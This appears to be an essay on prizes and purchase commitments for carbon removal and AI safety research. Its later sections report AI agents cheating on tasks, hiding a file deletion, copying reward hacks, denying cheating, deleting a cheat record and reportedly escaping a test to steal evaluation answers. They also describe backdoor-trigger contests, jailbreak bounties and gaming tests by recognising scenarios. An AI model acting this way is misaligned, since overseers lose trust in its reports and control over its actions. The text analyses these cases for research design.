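Companies including Stripe, Google, Shopify and Anthropic added $915 million in June 2026, bringing the total commitment to $1.8 billion, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). Frontier's online dashboard, *Progress* (2026), listed contracts for 1,835,427 tonnes of carbon removal as of October, at a cost of $679 million, or about $370 a tonne. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, 5% of the amount under contract.

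That share is low partly because the contracts run for years and most of the suppliers are young. Deliveries are also rising, from about 23,000 tonnes in 2025 (Quartz, 2026) to 63,800 tonnes in roughly the eleven months before the October update. At that pace, the outstanding contracts would take about 25 years to fill. Frontier warns that some deliveries will be late and others may never come. Most of its money goes into offtake agreements, which pay on delivery, so the buyers lose little if a supplier fails. A smaller part goes into prepurchases, which pay in advance and carry more risk.

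To work out how much to pay for, a buyer has to make two subtractions:

net removal = carbon stored − carbon emitted in doing the work − carbon that would have stayed out of the air anyway

If a company buries wood waste containing 1,000 tonnes of carbon, but its trucks and machines emit 150 tonnes and 100 tonnes would have stayed in the wood anyway, the buyer should pay for 750 tonnes. Instruments can measure the buried carbon fairly well, but the amount that would have stayed in the wood without the company's help can only be estimated, and the supplier gains if the estimate is low.

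How much a buyer can measure depends on the method. When a machine filters carbon dioxide out of the air, a meter can measure the gas in the pipe that carries it underground. Planetary, which has a $31.3 million contract with Frontier's buyers, adds dissolved alkaline minerals to seawater so that the sea absorbs more carbon dioxide. The company can measure what it adds and how the water changes nearby, but the gas enters the sea over a wide area and many months, so most of the removal has to be estimated with a computer model of the ocean. Frontier (2025) gave Planetary's measurement and safety procedures as a reason for choosing it, and noted that Planetary's pilot project had delivered the first verified tonnes from this method.

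Frontier therefore does much of its checking before it signs a contract. More than 60 technical reviewers help it assess suppliers, according to Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal*, and it does not know in advance how many tonnes it will buy or at what price. Despite the title, Frontier is closer to a large fund for advance purchase agreements than to an AMC. Choosing suppliers by hand is sensible when measurement is this hard, but it gives up some of the openness that makes pull funding attractive.

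The scheme may still have drawn companies into the field. Frontier (2024) surveyed one group of prepurchase suppliers, and 67% of founders said Frontier's launch had played a role in their decision to start a carbon removal company. These founders had just received money from Frontier, so their answers may be biased. The industry delivered roughly 35,000 tonnes of long-lasting removal in 2024, three times as much as the year before, but the world may need 5 to 10 billion tonnes a year by 2050.

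### A contest with finalists and no winner

XPRIZE launched a $15 million contest in December 2020 for substitutes for chicken breast and fish fillets. It promised the top three teams $7 million, $2 million and $1 million. Six teams reached the final in July 2024, and that autumn XPRIZE told them that nobody had won. It had already paid $3 million at the semifinals.

AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists* reported both sides of the dispute that followed. Four finalists said in a joint statement that all the teams had met the pass/fail criteria, so under the rules the three highest-scoring teams should have won. One of the judges, the food scientist Kantha Shelke, replied that no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant answered that the public guidelines did not mention a minimum score. All of them could be right, because a team can pass every pass/fail test and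 still fall below a minimum score it didn't know about.

The judges seem to have been well qualified. According to The National (2024), they included food scientists, chefs, business experts and specialists in environmental impact. But the terms gave them "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to name a winner, as XPRIZE (2024) pointed out when it announced the result. Such a clause exposes contestants to something close to hold-up, with the judges in the buyer's place.

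XPRIZE had also changed the terms halfway through the contest, giving the main sponsor a 90-day right of first refusal on investments in the teams and on licences for their products. Several better-known companies dropped out, since start-ups that were raising money could not easily accept the delay. Some people in the industry suspected that the sponsor later lost interest in the products, but they offered no evidence.

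When a contest goes wrong, contestants lose the money and effort they put into it as well as the prize. Rethink Priorities guesses that a large prize typically attracts two to ten times its value in private money, and none of that comes back if the judges name no winner. One finalist told AgFunderNews that teams had also diverted effort into products made for the contest. Matching the protein content of meat, for example, could make the food taste worse and be harder to sell.

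Another XPRIZE contest offered a $1.5 million grand prize to a team that could train 5,000 workers and place them in jobs in three industries within ten months. XPRIZE announced that no team had managed it. Contestants can count workers for themselves, so they have less reason to suspect the judges. The food contest tried to reward something harder to count, but XPRIZE could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing a minimum score at the start or guaranteeing a prize to the best entry.

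### What a stranger can check

AI safety research has no equivalent of the FDA either, and some of its results are much easier to check than others. The table ranks some of them by how easily a stranger with no reason to trust the seller could check them.

| Result | How to check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof | Run it through free software | Whether the theorem matters |
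| The trigger that someone planted in a model | Compare the answer with the one the organisers hold | Whether the same method finds triggers that nobody planted |
| A monitor that catches sabotage by an AI | Score it on hidden cases of staged sabotage | Whether real sabotage would look like the staged kind |
| A tamper-resistant device that monitors AI chips | Pay skilled people to attack it | Whether a better attacker would get through |
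| An AI agent that rarely cheats | Run it many times on private tasks | Whether it behaves the same way outside the test |
| A claim that a model is not misaligned | Ask experts with inside access | Most of the original question |

The order would be different if it depended on how easily a funder could write the specification. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* puts hardware for monitoring AI chips at the top for that reason. But a detailed specification doesn't make a device easy to check. A successful attack proves that the device is insecure, but repeated failures may only mean that the attackers weren't good enough. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that people will be able to get round such devices until researchers make substantial progress.

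The funder also needs to choose the attackers, because a company that gets paid if its device survives would prefer weak ones. If the funder pays the attackers for each successful break, they have a reason to try hard, and a break is usually easy to demonstrate.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No person could read that much in a reasonable time, but volunteers certified the proof as correct the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

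The result had to meet four criteria. The Lean statement had to be a correct statement of the Riemann hypothesis, the code had to compile, the theorem it proved had to be exactly that statement, and independent checking programs had to accept the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of the independent programs accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

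Software can check everything except whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. Checking this was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had examined it. It can be hard in other cases. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's "natural numbers" include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

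A mistake like this is much harder to find in a long statement. The Lean version of one famous theorem about symmetry depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. OpenAI recently released 290 results with Lean code. In around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. A funder who had promised to pay for every paper that came with working Lean code would have paid for these too.

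The checking software can be wrong too. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people found several in Lean and similar programs. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The Lean volunteers used it to check the Riemann proof.

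For AI safety, the hard part is finding a theorem worth paying for. A company might prove that a monitoring program blocks every message on a list of forbidden instructions, but the proof doesn't help if a dangerous instruction isn't on the list. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about safety rules. A government may be able to verify that a model scores below a limit on a risk test, but it needs a separate argument that the limit makes anyone safer.

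### Triggers with a known answer

A planted trigger is almost as easy to check as a proof. In this kind of contest, the organisers train a model to behave normally until it sees a certain phrase, and contestants try to find the phrase. Anyone who thinks they have found it can type it in and see what happens. Delaney mentions a $50,000 contest of this kind, run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

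The weakness of this test is that people planted the trigger. A method that finds a phrase chosen by a contest organiser may not find bad behaviour that a model picked up by accident during training, because there may be no single phrase to find. The funder can make the test harder by using many models, some with different kinds of hidden behaviour planted by different designers and some with none. If a contestant reports a trigger in a clean model, the funder learns that the method produces false alarms.

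### No test for a trustworthy model

An AI model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Nobody knows whether a real model is misaligned, and a model that behaves well in every test may have recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that severe, undetected misalignment throughout its models is very unlikely. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training and an assessment of the current models' behaviour. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

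METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, examined that argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low as of July. But their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

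If a funder had promised money for a model that independent reviewers judged low-risk, it would probably have had to pay, even though the model was low-risk because of its limited abilities and not because of any progress in alignment. A more capable model with the same safeguards might fail the same review a year later.

The review was also far from a check that a stranger could carry out. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than an outsider would conclude from the public evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed no conclusions while the company reviewed their text. A company that stood to receive $100 million for a favourable verdict would be much more tempted to use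 such powers.

Better access makes the check more useful but doesn't make it a test. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for a November review of a different section, about AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Experts with good access can still disagree with a company about whether its models have crossed its own threshold, so a payment that depended on the threshold would have led to a dispute.

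### How often an agent cheats

A narrower claim is easier to test. Gray Swan, a security start-up, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks and published the results in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

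Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports each model's average rate of cheating across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The gap between the best and the worst is far too large to be an accident of the test. The gap between the first two is less reliable, because a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. A funder could reasonably use such a test to tell good models from bad ones, but it would be unwise to award a large prize based on a difference of three percentage points.

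### What happens when the test is worth money

These scores are also more informative because nobody is paid for them. When money depends on a score, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which may have little to do with what the score is meant to measure. This is known as Goodhart's law.

A buyer might offer a $10 million prize for an agent that cheats in no more than one of 125 test runs. If making the agent honest costs $8 million, and training it to recognise the test scenarios and behave well in those costs $200,000, both agents would pass, but a team that took the second approach would make nearly five times as much profit.

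A team can also win by luck. An agent that cheats 3% of the time has an 11% chance of getting through 125 independent runs with no more than one cheat. If the team can enter ten equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 68%. The funder can reduce the team's overall chance to about 7% by making the winning version repeat the test on new scenarios, with only one attempt allowed.

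AI agents may do much of the work on such contests, and they readily exploit payout rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work that passed the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else cheat. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record showed that it had been rejected. A funder who publishes disqualified entries as a warning might therefore teach other contestants' agents to cheat in the same way.

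Asking an agent whether it cheated is a weak safeguard. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

### Secret tests and second opinions

Contestants cannot train for a test they haven't seen. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they don't end up in models' training data. Private tests also have to be guarded. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

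Secrecy can also bring back the XPRIZE problem, since contestants cannot tell whether the judges changed the test after seeing the entries. The funder can deal with this by publishing the rules, the pass mark, some sample tasks and a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret tasks. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file of secret tasks, and changing even one word of the file changes the code. When the contest ends, the funder releases the tasks so that anyone can check that the code matches.

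Another approach is to set traps for cheaters. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in computer tasks so that software can detect any agent that uses them. The funder then doesn't have to rely on people or other AI models, which are both unreliable at spotting cheating. But a trap catches only the kind of cheating it was designed for, and contestants will learn to avoid any trap that becomes well known.

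Independent replication can catch problems that the funder did not foresee. A second team runs the contestant's method on its own computers, with new data, and gets the same fee whatever it finds. The Riemann proof had many such independent checks, because separate people had written the checking programs in different programming languages. Replicating an AI safety result may require weeks of expert work and access to a company's private model, so the funder should budget for the work and write the access into the contract before anyone enters.

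### Holding the money back

Some faults appear only after a result has been in use for a while. To guard against these, the funder can delay payment, or pay at once and keep the right to take the money back (a clawback).

In the $10 million example, an honest team keeps $2 million after its costs, while a dishonest one keeps $9.8 million unless someone catches it. If the funder can recover the whole prize from a cheat, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of catching one is above 78%. If the team has already spent half the money and the funder can recover only $5 million, cheating is more profitable even when detection is certain. Secret scenarios also help. If they raise the cost of gaming the test to $4 million, the chance of detection must exceed only 40% with full recovery, or 80% with half.

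Holding the prize in escrow until a later check avoids having to recover money from a company that has already spent it. But the delay also costs honest teams money. If a team borrows at 10% a year, $10 million in three years is worth $7.5 million today, which doesn't cover its $8 million cost. The prize would have to be at least $10.65 million for the team to break even. It is often more practical to pay enough at the start to keep the team solvent and the rest after the check.

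Delay also gives the judges more information. A reader commenting on Delaney's post suggested that a new jury could judge the same year's work each year for a decade. Later juries would know which work had proved useful, but contestants would have to guess what jurors they had never heard of would value.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A test can be secret, accurate and honestly run and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a funder pays AI companies $1,000 for each software flaw that their systems find and report to the software's maintainers. The companies report 5,000 flaws, and the maintainers fix 200 of them.

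The funder has then paid $5 million and got 200 repairs, at $25,000 each. The flaws are real, and the maintainers may fix more of them in time, but until they fix a flaw, it leaves the software no safer than before. Thousands of reports may also arrive faster than a small team, often of volunteers, can read them.

Paying for repairs would tie the money more closely to what the funder wants, though it would make the finder depend on other people. If only 4% of flaws get fixed, a finder who needs $1,000 for each flaw will want $25,000 for each repair, so the total bill is the same at first. But the finder now has a reason to look for flaws that matter to the maintainers and to send a working repair with the report. The funder could also pay the maintainers, who may be willing to fix flaws but lack the time.

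The buyer could go further and pay only when users have installed the repair, or when break-ins fall. Each step is closer to real security but depends on more things that the supplier cannot control, and the supplier will charge for that risk. Break-ins might also fall for reasons unrelated to the repair. For software flaws, installation is probably the last step worth tying payment to, because a stranger can still check it.

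## Buying AI safety results

AI safety funders do not seem to have set up an AMC yet, but they have run prize contests since 2017. The contests described here paid out less than $1 million in total and drew hundreds of entries, mostly ideas and examples of bad behaviour. They also introduced some newcomers to the field.

### Prizes for ideas

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, held a contest on how to make an AI model report what it knows, a problem ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Suppose a model watches a security camera and predicts what will happen next. If a thief feeds the camera a fake picture, the model may be able to tell, while a guard looking at the screen cannot. Training the model on answers that look right to the guard could teach it to report what the guard would believe instead of what the model knows.

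*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered $5,000 for any proposed training method that handled every counterexample ARC had already described. A proposal that could be broken only with a new idea could earn $50,000. ARC kept full discretion over the awards and said that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that eight people won a total of $70,000 in the first round. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, totalling $274,000. ARC's own later approach to ELK centred on a different open problem, how to formalise the assumption that two things are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

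The Inverse Scaling Prize, held later in 2022, asked for tasks on which large language models do worse than small ones. One winning task told the model to write a quotation that began "Absence makes the heart grow" and ended in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" instead. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper that came out of the contest, reports 99 submissions and 11 prizes. All 11 were third prizes of $5,000. The organisers wrote in *Inverse scaling prize second round winners* that they had found no problem serious enough for the $100,000 grand prize.

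Many of the findings did not last. Readers of that announcement pointed out that PaLM, a larger Google model, reversed the trend on most of the tasks, though it often still did little better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored nearly 100% on one of the tasks. A funder who had paid $100,000 for a lasting weakness in language models would have been disappointed, but the contest did produce a public set of tests and a useful warning about predicting how large models behave from small ones.

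The AI Alignment Awards ran two contests at about the same time, one on AI systems that learn the wrong goal in training and pursue it competently in other settings, and one on systems that resist being switched off. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but said most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards research contest*, the judges gave seven prizes and five honourable mentions.

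| Contest | Largest prize offered | Entries | Prizes | Largest prize paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK, 2022 | $50,000 | 197 | 32 | $20,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $100,000 | 99 | 11 | $5,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–23 | $100,000 | 118 | 7 | $16,000 |

None of the three paid its top prize. The organisers had said they would keep the big prizes for exceptional work, so they broke no promise, but the large sums on offer did not bring in breakthroughs within a few months. Contests like these also take up a lot of the organisers' time, which weakens one argument for prizes, that they let a funder spend more without hiring more experts to judge proposals. An earlier AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019, and entries fell from 40 in the first to 10 in the last. *2017–2019 AI alignment prize* names two bottlenecks, a lack of prestige and the time the contest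 demanded of its organisers.

### Bounties for bad behaviour

More recent contests have asked for things that are easier to check. For five weeks in 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, paid for examples of AI agents doing things their users did not want. Each entrant supplied a prompt and a self-contained computer environment, so Palisade could run an agent in it and watch. An AI judge sorted the results before people chose the winners (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, *Misalignment Bounty*, 2025).

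In the best entry to Palisade's contest, an agent was told to solve a puzzle by hand but wrote a program to do it instead. When the game marked the agent as a cheat, it tried to delete the file that recorded this. Palisade received 295 entries and paid nine winners a total of only $3,750. But entrants could keep adjusting a prompt until an agent misbehaved, so the examples are poor evidence of how often agents behave this way without such prompting. The judges also scored entries on "viral potential", so a good story could raise an entry's score.

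AI companies pay people who find failures in their products. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a filter meant to stop its model from answering questions about chemical weapons, and paid four successful contestants a total of $55,000. Later that year OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get its model to answer ten forbidden biology and chemistry questions. These bounties are the closest thing in AI safety to a regular purchase, because the company can repair the filter and make the offer again. The company also chooses which safeguard to expose, sets the price and judges the entries.

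Contestants in the $50,000 contest run by Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel could not always tell whether they had found a planted trigger, even though planted triggers should be easy to check. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by an entrant called tushard, reports that the planned trigger for the warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi. One of the larger models responded to a starting position for the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation. Jane Street also reported strange behaviour that nobody had planted, including unexpected text in German, which was a real finding about the model but not one the prize was meant to pay for.

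A later challenge, worth $51,200, dealt with some of this in advance. The organisers released seven models (one demonstration, five decoys and one with a live trigger) and published a cryptographic commitment to the answer before the start. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that every published scanner they could run on the models missed the trigger, and that a couple ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the one with the trigger. If that is right, the contest has already produced useful evidence about the scanners, whether or not anyone wins.

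### A puzzle solved in half an hour

AI can make a checkable result much cheaper to produce, as a cryptography bounty shows. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency supplied the starting numbers, or seeds, for some widely used encryption standards without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected a hidden weakness. According to rumour, an employee made the seeds by scrambling an English sentence, possibly "Jerry deserves a raise", and then forgot the wording.

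In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could work out the origin of five of the seeds. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* promised half the money for the first seed and half for all five, and allowed any method. Nobody claimed it for three years. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee then gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the rumour, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes.

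The rumour was wrong. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own version of the method to check it and then paying in full, although his original terms had assumed that the seeds came from a scrambled sentence. Because the winners gave the prize to charity, it tripled to $36,864 under the rules.

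The money probably had little to do with the work, which Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) says was done to settle concerns about the standard. But the case matters for anyone setting a price. If an attempt costs $10,000 and has a 10% chance of success, a solver needs a prize of $100,000 to break even on average. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $100 and the odds stay the same, $1,000 is enough, and a funder who promised $100,000 two years earlier pays a hundred times the amount needed.

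Some results may never become this cheap. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* puts the cost of each discovery at about $100,000, and puzzles that AI fails to solve in half an hour do not make the news. A funder who can't predict the cost can do as Valsorda did and reserve the right to lower or cancel the bounty with six months' notice. Someone already close to an answer would have time to finish, and the funder would not be stuck with an outdated price.

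### Three proposals

The first proposal, which Delaney made in July 2026, is to pay for chip-monitoring hardware. One such device would stop a data centre from training new models but still let it run finished ones. Governments that had agreed to pause training could then check that the others were complying. Delaney suggests either a prize for a prototype that meets cost and quality targets or an AMC for a set number of devices.

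Delaney is much less hopeful about a prize for solving alignment. Such a prize could be worth billions of dollars and pay out only when a varied panel of researchers agreed that the problem was solved. But progress will probably come in many small steps, which a single prize at the end would not reward. Rethink Priorities studied the same idea in 2022, in a quick review that took about 16 hours, and found that the main obstacle was the lack of a question that researchers could agree on and that was worth the money. It also worried that a huge prize might draw talented outsiders into making AI more powerful instead of safer.

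Prizes also discourage teams from sharing what they learn, so several may waste effort on the same dead end. Delaney proposes paying for partial results, and even for promising failures, if the team publishes them. ARC Prize (2026), an AI puzzle-solving contest unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, already does something similar. It awarded its first $37,500 milestone prize for open-source entries halfway through the competition.

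One commenter on Delaney's post favoured AMCs in particular but said that people who like prizes overrate large sums of money. The commenter thought organisers do better by seeking out possible entrants, giving quick feedback and making it easy to take part. The 2022 contests fit that view fairly well.

In a second proposal, experts would set the prices. Safety researchers would list many outcomes, then divide play money among the outcomes to show how much each was worth. Lawyers and economists would work out which outcomes a contract could describe, and the funder would post the prices. One illustrative price was $1.2 billion for automating a method of tracing how a model reaches its answers. Private investors could then back teams in return for a share of the winnings.

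Spending a few million dollars on design before committing billions seems sensible, but the experts would estimate what a result is worth, which is only the most a funder should pay. The price a team needs depends on its costs and odds of success, and researchers dividing play money have no special knowledge of other teams' costs. An outcome worth $1.2 billion might cost $5 million to produce. Some of the experts would probably also compete for the money, or work with people who would.

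Another objection is that AI agents may already be able to work on any problem defined well enough for a prize, by trying things and checking the score. The proposal's author replied that prizes are most useful where success is easy to recognise but nobody knows how to achieve it. Valsorda's puzzle fit that description, and an AI still solved it. Prizes can still be useful in such cases, but the right price is much harder to guess.

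The third proposal is an AMC for tools that help people audit AI models or understand how they work, with a top-up whenever an AI company pays to use one of the tools.

### Who would buy the second one?

A top-up only makes sense if somebody wants to buy the product repeatedly. Once a mathematician has proved a theorem, nobody needs to buy the proof again, so a prize is enough. Monitoring devices and audits are repeat purchases, because each data centre needs its own device and last year's audit provides little information about this year's model.

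| Result | Who might keep buying | Suitable payment |
|---|---|---|
| A proof or a discovery | Nobody | Prize |
| A way past a company's filter | The company | Standing bounty |
| A tool for understanding models | AI companies | AMC with a copayment |
| A monitoring device for chips | Governments, or data centres under a legal duty | Guaranteed purchase, tied to capacity |
| An independent audit | A pooled fund or a regulator | Multi-year contracts or an AMC |

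In the vaccine scheme, the copayment protected donors because countries wanted vaccines that worked. It would also protect donors who fund a tool that engineers use to find faults in their own models, since a company would not pay even a small share for a tool that found nothing. But a copayment could do harm with audits, because a company that wants a clean report may willingly pay its share for an auditor who finds nothing. Donors would then be subsidising the most lenient auditors.

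In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a different buyer, a common fund that AI companies would pay into and that would choose and pay the assessors. They cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor earned millions in consulting fees from it and overlooked signs of fraud. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. They would also make assessors change clients after a set period.

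A fund like this could be the repeat buyer that an AMC for audits needs. But the companies could stop paying after an unwelcome report. A binding multi-year commitment, with the money in escrow, would make that harder, just as it stopped vaccine donors from changing their minds.

Buyers for monitoring devices are harder to find. Few data centre owners would choose to install something that limits what they can do with their chips, so demand depends on a law or treaty that may never come. A company could build an excellent device and sell none. A top-up on each sale would not help that company, but a guaranteed purchase would, and the funder would store the devices until governments needed them.

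The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends push funding for a related technology, a small extra processor that would check what an AI chip does and restrict it if needed. The processor would work inside a case that wipes its secrets if anyone tampers with it. The Institute thinks no existing company has the right mix of skills and incentives to develop this in time, so it proposes a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to build a convincing prototype that industry could take over.

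Grants could pay for the prototype, when nobody yet knows quite what to specify, and a purchase commitment could then pay for the factory. If a treaty required 200,000 devices, a factory making 20,000 a month could supply them in ten months, while one making 2,000 a month would need more than eight years. As with vaccines, the funder would have to pay for the larger factory before anyone knew whether a treaty was coming.

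### Three teams at $20 million each

Suppose a funder wants a reliable way to find planted triggers, and three teams could work on it independently. Each needs $20 million. Their chances of success are 50%, 30% and 15%, and the funder pays every team that succeeds the same amount.

| Scheme | Paid in advance | Prize for each success | Expected total | Most the funder could owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
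| Pure push | $60 million | None | $60 million | $60 million |
| 85% push, 15% pull | $51 million | $20 million | $70 million | $111 million |
| Pure pull | None | $133 million | $127 million | $400 million |

The prize has to be large enough to attract the team least likely to succeed, which has a 0.15 chance. With pure pull funding, that team needs a prize of $133 million ($20 million divided by 0.15), and the three teams' chances add up to 0.95 expected successes. In the mixed scheme, each team risks only $3 million, so a $20 million prize is enough ($3 million divided by 0.15).

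All three schemes give the funder about a 70% chance of at least one success. Without the weakest team, the chance would be 65%, and the funder would save $20 million under pure push, $28 million under the mixed scheme and $73 million under pure pull. If the first working method is worth $500 million and a second adds nothing, the weakest team's extra five percentage points are worth about $26 million. That would justify including the team under pure push, but not under the other two schemes.

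A single shared pot, as in Sayed and Snyder's model, would have to be about $205 million, roughly half of the $400 million, to attract the weakest team. The expected cost would rise to $144 million because the weakest team would often have to share the pot with a stronger one.

These figures assume that the funder has already found the three teams. Opening the mixed scheme's $20 million prize to outsiders would reach some teams the funder had missed. An outsider with no grant and a 60% chance of winning the prize would take part if it could do the work for less than $12 million.

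Cheap AI labour would narrow the cost gap between the schemes. If each team needed only $2 million, every figure in the table would fall by 90%, and pure pull would cost about $7 million more than pure push instead of $67 million. A funder might gladly pay the extra $7 million to avoid choosing the teams.

### Money and machines before the result

The pure pull figure leaves out the cost of waiting. Suppose the teams spend their $20 million at the start and collect any prize two years later, and their investors want a return of 30% a year. The prize has to rise to $225 million and the expected total to $214 million. The mixed scheme's expected total rises much less, from $70 million to $83 million, because the teams have to raise only $3 million each. A small non-profit may not be able to raise the money at all.

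Delaney sees an advantage in paying late. If a donor's investments are growing quickly, as shares in AI companies have been, a prize paid in a few years costs less in today's money than a grant of the same size paid now. A reader replied that this works only if the donor expects a higher return than the contestants do. If both expect to double their money in a year, contestants will want twice as much to wait a year, and the donor gains nothing.

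Designing a large scheme also takes time. The first pneumococcal contracts came five years after the working group's report on vaccine commitments. A specification for AI research that took that long to negotiate would probably be out of date before anyone signed it. Several of the Inverse Scaling tasks stopped working within months, and Delaney notes that a technique central to research into how models work has already fallen out of favour. Small contests are much quicker to set up, and Palisade's was over in five weeks.

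Grants can start sooner. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners have raised £27 million for the Alignment Project, which pays for researchers' time and computing power. The first round drew more than 800 applications, and the Institute has announced 60 grantees. Choosing them also took expert time, but grantees do not have to finance the work themselves.

For vaccines, governments could save time by paying for factories before the trials ended. The nearest equivalents in AI safety are computing power, access to models and people trained to check the results. The Jane Street contest shows why the first two matter. Its models had 671 billion parameters each, far too many for an ordinary contestant to run at home. zxsimon writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that contestants received the full models and an online service for querying them and seeing some of their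 internal activity. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another entrant made no progress with the online service and had to examine the models directly. A larger prize would not have helped someone who lacked the hardware for that.

A contest can supply these things itself. In a US government competition to find and repair software flaws, every team got an AI model and a computing budget (Trail of Bits, 2025). The top two teams, with Trail of Bits in second place, spent the most on AI queries.

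Trained evaluators take longer to provide. If ten teams finish in the same month and each result needs 200 hours of checking, two evaluators who can each spend 100 hours a month on it will take ten months. Ten evaluators would take two months. At $300,000 each, the extra eight would cost $2.4 million a year, and some of them would have nothing to do if most of the teams failed. That is small next to the $60 million in the three-team example, but the funder has to spend it before results arrive, because training an evaluator takes more than a week.

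The people who act on results may also need money in advance. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had used its models to find and report 5,087 flaws in open-source software, and knew of fixes for only 629.

### A promise to hire an auditor

Companies may promise to buy safety work without ordering any particular amount of it. On 29 September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

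The deadline gives the companies a reason to act soon, which most of the prizes lacked. But the reported terms do not include the number of audits the companies will buy, the price or how thorough the work must be, so an audit firm cannot borrow against them or use them to justify training twenty new staff. Six companies looking for auditors in the same few weeks may compete for the few who already have the skills, as vaccine makers competed for bags in 2021. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor also depends on that company for its next contract.

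Under a purchase commitment, the same six companies might instead each sign a contract to pay $10 million a year for five years into an independent fund, which would order audits to a published standard. With $300 million of business guaranteed, audit firms could start hiring before they received the first models to inspect.
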